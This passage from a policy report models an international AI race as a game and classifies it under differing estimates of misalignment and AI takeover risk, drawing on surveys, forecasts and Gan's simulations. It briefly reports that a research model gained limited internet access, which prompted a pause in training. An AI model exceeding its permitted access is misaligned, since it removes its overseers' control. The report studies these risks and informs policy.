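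The 31% comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, a decade before the one by Grace and colleagues. The figure also includes outcomes that are merely bad, which may be much less serious than a loss of control that ruins both rivals.

Even so, 15% is a reasonable summary of what AI researchers said in 2023. It is close to the mean answers to two of the extinction questions (14.4% and 16.2%), though well above the medians. Roussel and colleagues could have cited those means directly.

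Using 15% as the risk of racing is harder to defend, because nobody asked the respondents to assume a race. Suppose they thought a race 80% likely, and their 15% estimate averaged the risks of racing and careful development, weighted by likelihood. If they considered careful development perfectly safe, their estimate for racing would be about 19%. If they put the risk of careful development at 5%, the risk of racing would be 17.5%, and haste would add 12.5 percentage points. If they thought the risk was 15% at any speed, haste would add nothing. (These calculations are this report's own.) The survey results fit all three cases, but only the added risk affects a choice between racing and developing carefully.

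### Estimates that assume a particular pace

A few forecasters do give separate estimates for fast and slow development. The AI Futures Project, whose 75% risk Gan uses for development at full speed, estimates that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors had to estimate each company's risk and governments capped it. The group prefers a much slower plan. In the scenario in its *AI 2040*, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Development would be spread over "many, many years" instead of a single year, as a co-author of the plan told Axios in *First look* (2026).

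Even with a careful, verified slowdown, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He and his colleagues put the chance that the world adopts such a plan at only 5–20%. Roussel and colleagues use the same 15% risk of catastrophe for a race.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a similar range in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover if strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and 75% if developers make almost no dedicated effort. His intermediate plans assume that the US government secures a lead of one to three years, or that the leading company is two to nine months ahead.

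In these estimates, the gap in risk between the best and worst cases is 60 percentage points for the AI Futures Project and 68 for Greenblatt, about four times the total risk of 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model. Speed explains only part of the gap, because the slow plans also bring international cooperation and far more safety research. A country that slowed down alone would not get all those benefits.

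The two estimates also start from a very high level of risk. Gan tries a lower starting point of 25% and assumes that the system of outside assessments would reduce the danger in the same proportion. (Strictly, the cumulative hazard falls by the same proportion, which is slightly different from the probability.) The same method can be applied to the 15% of Roussel and colleagues and the 5% median of AI researchers:

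| Risk at full speed | Risk with outside assessments and caps | Added by haste |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| 15% | 5.8% | 9 points |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3 points |

The last two rows are this report's own calculations. They suggest that people who agree about how well careful development works can still disagree greatly about how many percentage points haste adds to the risk, because they disagree about the overall danger.

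AI researchers in general are less convinced that slower is safer. Grace and colleagues asked what global rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. These answers show that the AI Futures Project's view is far from a consensus, but they are not direct estimates of risk, since someone could accept more danger in exchange for earlier medical advances.

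The same survey contains weak evidence that respondents did not think faster arrival would make AI much more dangerous. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at everything moved 13 years closer, yet their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. However, respondents may not have thought through the connection, or may have changed their minds about other things in the meantime.

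The argument for a large effect depends partly on whether developers can stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that discovering a system is unsafe helps little if nobody can prevent its release. They call the ability to hold back "capability restraint", a term from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and argue that many kinds of safety research are of little use without it. Extra time for research could therefore achieve less than forecasters expect if rivals still forced developers to ignore the results.

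Christiano makes a related argument about theft. He thinks that if a leading lab built a dangerous system and delayed its release, an adversary could steal the system or the methods behind it and race ahead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he therefore wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which could take six to 12 months. On this argument, the danger of racing depends on whether a rival exists. That is a reason to think the haste multiplier, k, is above 1, but we can't infer from it whether k is above 2.

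### One racer or two

None of these surveys and forecasts estimates both the risk if exactly one side races and the risk if both do. The most useful substitutes are the calculations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which concerns an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. For one part of the analysis, Gan simply assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

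The first racer then adds 10 points of risk and the second adds 20, so a joint race adds three times as much risk as a lone one. That exceeds the factor of two that chicken usually requires, but Gan's payoffs still produce a prisoner's dilemma because Gan assigns a very high value to strategic control. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not as estimates.

Another part of the paper simulates a leader and a follower that is six months behind. At full speed, the leader's own AI again causes a catastrophe 75% of the time. The simulation gives these risks if one or both countries pause for 12 months while continuing safety research:

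| Who races at first | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither | 27% |
| Only the follower | 29% |
| Only the leader | Between 75% and 80% |
| Both | 80% |

We derived the third row from the other figures. The follower's AI can add at most 5 percentage points to the leader's 75%, and pausing should not make that AI more dangerous.

In this simulation, the haste multiplier depends on who is already racing. If the follower is already racing, the leader adds 51 points by joining, which raises the added risk from 2 points to 53, or about 26 times as much. The exact multiple is unreliable because the 2 points come from rounded figures. If the leader is already racing, the follower adds at most 5 points, and the multiplier is no higher than about 1.1. Most of the danger comes from the more advanced AI, so the added risk depends mainly on whether the leader races.

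These results also depend on Gan's assumption that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes developing its AI, perhaps because that country can then protect itself and others. With a mutual pause of 24 months, the risk is 7% under that assumption, but 79% if each country's AI remains dangerous until that country has finished. A forecaster's view of what happens after the first superintelligence can therefore affect the risk estimate more than their view of haste.

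Restraint by the leader alone can increase the danger. Gan tests a domestic rule that limits the leader's risk each month while the follower keeps racing. The rule makes the leader's AI safer but raises the total risk, because it slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and run a second very capable and dangerous system. A leader under this rule would make the world safer by going faster, which means a haste multiplier below 1.

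Gan's earlier model of three competing labs gives a different pattern, closer to that of independent projects. If all three labs follow a common limit on capability research, the risk is about 6%. If only one does, the other two respond by cutting the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk is 57%. If all three race, the risk is 75%. The third racer adds 18 points, less than the average of about 25 for each of the first two.

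### What developers did in 2026

Developers' behaviour gives some indirect evidence of how competition affects safety. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*.

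These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop while its rivals continue, so competition has not eliminated all caution. But they were short. Eleven days is about 2% of the 18 months that the AI Futures Project allows for the dangerous final stage of a race. To learn anything about k, we would have to know how much longer OpenAI would have paused without close rivals.

Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that November calling Anthropic unsafe, and gave this decision as one of its reasons. A company that no longer promises to stop on its own probably expects to be worse off if it holds back while others race. It might expect to lose customers, or it might think that its racing adds little danger. The decision does not by itself show that risk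 has risen, because a company can drop a promise to pause without doing less safety work.

The clearest evidence of greater speed comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Constantin lists this finding among the reasons for Christiano's alarm. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

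If safety research has not accelerated as much, developers now have less of it to rely on at each level of capability. But a developer with no rivals could also use AI to speed up its research, which would make both lone and joint races more dangerous. The finding would be evidence of a higher k only if competition had led Anthropic to automate research sooner, or check the results less carefully, than it would have without rivals.

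## How the classification shifts with the estimates

Published estimates of misalignment risk run from below 1% to 99%, and nobody has measured how much danger a second racer would add. Changing one input at a time in the model with separate risks for lone racing (p1) and joint racing (p2) shows that only some of these disagreements change which game the race is. The calculations below are this report's own unless credited to a source.

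In that model, a country holds back if racing would raise the risk by more than t, the break-even risk. The first country to race raises the risk by p1, and the second raises it by a further p2 − p1. A lone racer has an 80% chance of finishing first (q = 0.8) unless otherwise stated.

### How much worse catastrophe is than losing

The break-even risk depends on the harm ratio, D/(A − B), which is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing. In the running example, the harm is 400 and the gap is 80, so the ratio is 5.

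Suppose a government is certain to lose the race but could make victory certain by accepting some risk of catastrophe. It would accept a risk of up to 20% if the ratio is 5, but no more than 1% if the ratio is 100.

When q is 0.8, the break-even risk is 30% divided by the cost ratio. The table gives the game for two pairs of risks with the same lone-racing risk:

| Cost ratio | Break-even risk (t) | Game if risks are 5% and 15% | Game if risks are 5% and 7.5% |
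|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 6% | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 3% | Harmony | Stag hunt |
| 100 | 0.3% | Harmony | Harmony |

If the risk is 5% with one racer and 15% with two, the second racer adds 10 percentage points. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma at ratios below 3, chicken between 3 and 6, and harmony above 6. If the risk with two racers is only 7.5%, the second racer adds 2.5 points, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma at ratios below 6, a stag hunt between 6 and 12, and harmony above 12.

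If the risk is 5% with one racer and 15% with two, we would need to know the cost ratio to within a factor of two to be confident that the game is chicken. The range of ratios that make it chicken is wider if the second racer adds more danger. With risks of 5% and 30%, it runs from 1.2 to 6.

Papenhausen's two estimates of the ratio of doom to victory, a conservative 9 and a plausible 99, show how hard it is to be that precise. Losing in that model is as bad as winning is good, so the gap between winning and losing is twice the value of winning. Dividing by that gap gives cost ratios of roughly 4.5 and 50. With risks of 5% and 15%, the game is chicken under the conservative estimate and harmony under the plausible one.

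### When catastrophe counts for almost everything

At a cost ratio of 100, a country would refuse to start a race that added more than 0.3 percentage points to the risk. Even a risk of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median estimate, would deter it if haste caused all of that risk.

Some people would put the ratio much higher because they give extinction an almost unlimited negative value, counting all the future human lives it would prevent. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. By the same logic, preventing extinction would always be everyone's top priority.

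The model has the same problem. At a ratio of one million, the break-even risk is 0.00003%, so racing alone is a mistake on nearly any estimate of the danger. The game is then harmony, or a stag hunt if the second racer adds almost no risk. Evidence about alignment hardly affects the result, which should make us suspicious of the ratio.

Caring about the distant future doesn't have to produce a ratio in the thousands, though, because someone who values all future lives may also care a great deal about which side shapes them. If the catastrophe and the gap between winning and losing both become 1,000 times as important, the cost ratio stays the same and so does the game. A ratio in the thousands requires a government that cares far more about humanity's survival than about who wins.

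High ratios also make the classification depend on probabilities that nobody can check in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports a figure below 1%. They calculate that a standard scoring rule would need around a hundred million forecasts to detect this bias reliably. At a cost ratio of 5, the bias would not matter, because 1% is well below the break-even risk of 6%. At a ratio of 100, the break-even risk is below 1%, so the forecaster would advise every country against starting a race, even if the true risk were one in a million.

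### Easy, moderate and hard alignment

Harder alignment makes a collision more likely, which makes the race more like chicken, but only up to a point. Chicken also requires a lone race to be fairly safe, which is impossible when alignment is very hard.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three broad possibilities. In optimistic scenarios, techniques that developers already have are largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, people simply cannot control a system much more capable than themselves. The risks below are invented to match these descriptions, with the running example's payoffs and a break-even risk of 6%:

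| Alignment | p1 | p2 | Added by second racer | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 80 | 60 | 32 | 52 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Moderate | 5% | 30% | 25 points | 64 | 60 | 16 | −60 | Chicken |
| Hard | 80% | 85% | 5 points | −236 | 60 | −284 | −280 | Stag hunt |

If alignment is easy, even two hasty projects are fairly safe, so neither country has much reason to hold back. If it is moderately hard, projects are safe if they take care but not if they rush. A lone racer has enough of a lead to do most of the necessary safety work, while two close rivals do not. If alignment is hard, one hasty project will probably end in catastrophe, so a second can add little to the risk.

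In the hard case, which is a stag hunt, mutual restraint should be easy to reach. Racing against a restrained rival is so disastrous that a country does better to hold back if it sees more than a 1.3% chance that its rival will too.

However, this assumes that careful development is perfectly safe, which is unlikely if hasty development fails 80% of the time. If careful development has a 75% risk of catastrophe, the first and second racers each add only 5 points of risk, which is below 6. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries race towards a probable catastrophe because careful development would hardly be any safer.

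If restraint instead means that nobody builds superintelligence, the first racer again adds the full 80 points. With the status quo worth 60, the game goes back to being a stag hunt. So if alignment is hard, an agreement to develop carefully would be fragile and nearly useless, while a ban could be stable. Anthropic similarly says that in its pessimistic scenarios, people must not develop or deploy very advanced AI.

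Governments may not be able to tell which case they are in. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose a government has ruled out the moderate case but can't tell easy alignment from hard. If it thinks hard alignment is more than about 6.3% likely, its estimate of the lone-racing risk exceeds 6% and the game becomes a stag hunt. The game never becomes chicken, because a second racer adds at most 5 percentage points to the risk in either case.

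### Averaging over uncertainty

A government that is unsure how hard alignment is can take a weighted average of the risk in each case. In the model, each percentage point of risk lowers a country's payoff by 4, whether the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from 80% to 81%. Payoffs are therefore linear in risk, and a country's expected payoff depends only on its mean estimate of the risk.

With weights of 70% on easy alignment, 28% on moderate and 2% on hard, the mean lone-racing risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.28 × 5% + 0.02 × 80% = 3.7%. The same calculation gives a joint-racing risk of 11.5%. The second racer adds 7.8 points, so the game is chicken. Other weights can produce any of the four games:

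| Weight on easy, moderate, hard | Mean p1 | Mean p2 | Added by second racer | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 5.2% | 7.6% | 2.4 points | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 85%, 5%, 10% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 2.6 points | Stag hunt |
| 70%, 28%, 2% | 3.7% | 11.5% | 7.8 points | Chicken |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 10.5% | 21.5% | 11 points | Harmony |

The top three rows have the same median risks, 1% for a lone race and 2% for a joint one. A government that used its median would classify all three as prisoner's dilemmas, but it would be ignoring the less likely cases, which account for most of the expected loss.

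The bottom row is harmony even though none of the three cases is harmony on its own. The chance that alignment is hard deters the first racer, because 8 of the 10.5 points that racer adds come from the hard case. The chance that alignment is moderately hard deters the second, because 10 of the 11 points that racer adds come from the moderate case.

This combination of fears can keep both countries from racing as long as neither learns how hard alignment is. With the weights in the bottom row, both hold back, get 60 each and face no risk. Suppose instead that research reveals which case is true before they choose. If alignment is easy, both race and get 52. If it is moderate, one races and the other yields, for an average of 40. If it is hard, both hold back and get 60. Averaged over the three cases, each country's expected payoff falls to 48, and the risk rises from 0% to 3%.

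Learning the truth would help with weights of 70%, 28% and 2%. If one country races and the other yields, the risk is 3.7% while they remain uncertain but 2.8% if they find out first, and their average payoff rises from 45.2 to 48.8. Research into how hard alignment is can therefore make a race more or less dangerous, depending on what governments believed beforehand. (Research that makes alignment easier is a separate matter, since it changes the risks themselves.)

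The difference between a mean and a typical value also affects published estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates surveyed people about six steps that would lead to such a catastrophe, then repeatedly drew one answer for each step at random and multiplied the answers. More than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, but the simple mean was about 9.6% because a small share of the worlds were extremely dangerous.

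A country deciding whether to race needs the mean, although Bates argues that "means are misleading" here, and someone who wants to know what the world is probably like should look at the whole distribution. With a break-even risk of 6%, the country would start a race if it used 1.6% as the lone-racing risk and hold back if it used 9.6%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, a common way to combine forecasts. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts, one who puts a probability at 1% and another who puts it at 10%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 3.2%, while the simple average of their probabilities is 5.5%. At a cost ratio of 6, the break-even risk is 5%, which falls between these two results, so the method used would determine whether a country raced alone.

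The post recommends the simple average for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust. That seems right if one expert has understood the problem and the other has not. If both have considered each other's arguments, the geometric mean may give a better forecast. A government therefore has to decide why its experts disagree before it can choose which mean to use.

### The speed gain and the price of defeat

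So far, racing alone has always given a country an 80% chance of finishing first. If safety work causes less delay, haste brings a smaller advantage and the break-even risk falls. With the cost ratio at 5:

| Lone racer's chance of finishing first (q) | Break-even risk (t) | Game if risks are 5% and 15% | Game if risks are 5% and 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1% | Harmony | Harmony |
| 70% | 4% | Harmony | Stag hunt |
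| 80% | 6% | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 95% | 9% | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |

At a cost ratio of 5, the break-even risk can't exceed 10% even if a lone racer is certain to win. With risks of 5% and 15%, no realistic speed gain produces a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who accepts those risk estimates and still thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma must therefore think that losing is worse, or catastrophe less bad, than a ratio of 5 implies.

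In practice, the speed gain and the risks would change together. Suppose countries could race less recklessly, so that a lone racer had a 65% chance of finishing first and the risk fell to 2.5% with one racer and 5% with two. Each racer would then add 2.5 percentage points of risk, less than the break-even 3, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. So moderate haste can be harder to prevent than extreme haste, because the risk each country adds by racing is too small to deter it.

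Beliefs about losing the race can have an even larger effect. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes superintelligence as a prize that would also be "an existential risk should the race be lost". It says that opponents of a slowdown often cite this risk.

In the running example, first place is worth 100. With risks of 5% and 15%, the game is harmony if second place is worth more than 33, chicken if between −33 and 33, and a prisoner's dilemma if less than −33. A government can therefore accept safety researchers' estimates of the risk and still race, because it is more afraid of its rival than they are.

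The value of winning also matters more than the risk in the agreement that Aarne and Petrie model, at least over the values they consider likely. In their main example, the risk is 10%, the value of winning is 1.5, and cheating becomes worthwhile at a 74% chance of winning. Halving the risk lowers that threshold to 70%, while instead raising the value of winning to 2 lowers it to 56%.

Two governments may also reach different estimates. Roussel and colleagues expect these differences to affect whether a moratorium is rational, but leave the analysis to future work. In the two-risk model, the effect depends on what the more worried government believes about a second racer.

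Suppose one government thinks alignment is easy and races regardless of what its rival does. If the rival is more worried, and puts the misalignment risk at 5% if only the first government races and 30% if both do, its best reply is to yield. The disagreement then determines who races, and the more careful government loses because of its caution. If the worried government instead puts the risks at 8% and 12%, joining would add only 4 percentage points, so it races too, as a country with an unconvinced rival does in RAND's model.

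### Whether invented inputs make the exercise empty

Someone could object that all these results come from made-up numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can justify a probability of extinction from AI well enough to base policy on it. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to an AI takeover. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids partly by calculation, because they understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI development. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

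They point to the 2022 forecasting tournament that produced the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate. The AI experts in that tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, yet a quarter of them still put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. If we treat those estimates as lone-racing risks, which is not what the experts were asked for, they cover all four games at a break-even risk of 6%:

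| Lone-racing risk | If a joint race is 1.25 times as dangerous | If it is 4 times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (lower quartile) | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3% (median) | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| 12% (upper quartile) | Stag hunt | Harmony |

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows that even a careful calculation can be unstable. It starts from a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which four things could save humanity. Technical barriers or a ban could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Failing that, the AI could be aligned, or people could detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%.

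Grossi then observes that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, so oversight is more likely to fail if alignment has failed. Allowing for this raises the chance of doom to about 9.4%. But if there are also four ways to survive that nobody has thought of, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance drops to 0.39%. Since we can't know how many such ways exist, Grossi doubts that any number or range is justified. If the break-even risk is 6%, these small changes in assumptions would reverse a country's decision to race.

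The classification shifts with the estimates, which is a good reason not to call the race chicken or a stag hunt based on any one set of them. It is a weaker reason to stop comparing the games, since a government that races relies on some estimate anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want governments to restrict people's freedom. This principle is reasonable for domestic law but harder to apply to a race between states, because a government that declines to restrict its own developers exposes people in other countries to the danger without their consent.

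Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends using probabilities partly because they make forecasters accountable. Over time, people can see who has predicted AI progress accurately. These track records help with questions that will soon have answers, such as how capable the next models will be, but they are only weak evidence that a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk is reliable.

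A better defence of the model is that it helps identify which disagreements about risk would change a country's choice. If the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both treated as lone-racing risks, a country facing a restrained rival would race on either estimate at a cost ratio of 5 and hold back on either at 100. The estimates lead to different choices only at ratios between 10 and about 79, so a government outside that range can make this choice without deciding which group to believe.

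McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues ranked questions in a similar way in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, produced 75 forecasting questions, and scored questions by how much knowing the answers would help predict whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

The most useful question for telling the four games apart may be how much danger a second racer adds. Knowing exactly how dangerous one hasty project is would usually still leave two possible games, either prisoner's dilemma and chicken or stag hunt and harmony. A single probability of doom isn't enough to tell which of the two it is, no matter how many experts contribute to the estimate.

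Restraint may also change the risks in ways the model leaves out. Grossi describes a ban that cuts off funding for AI research but fails to stop someone from building a powerful system, which people are then less prepared to control. Suppose a failed agreement raises the lone-racing risk from 5% to 10%, because the restrained country's researchers have fallen behind, while the joint-racing risk stays at 15%. At a break-even risk of 6%, the game changes from chicken to a stag hunt, so the country that had planned to yield would race instead.

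Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates. Sharing the benefits of AI with the loser is nearly such a policy in this model. It narrows the gap between winning and losing, which lowers the break-even risk for any p1 and p2.
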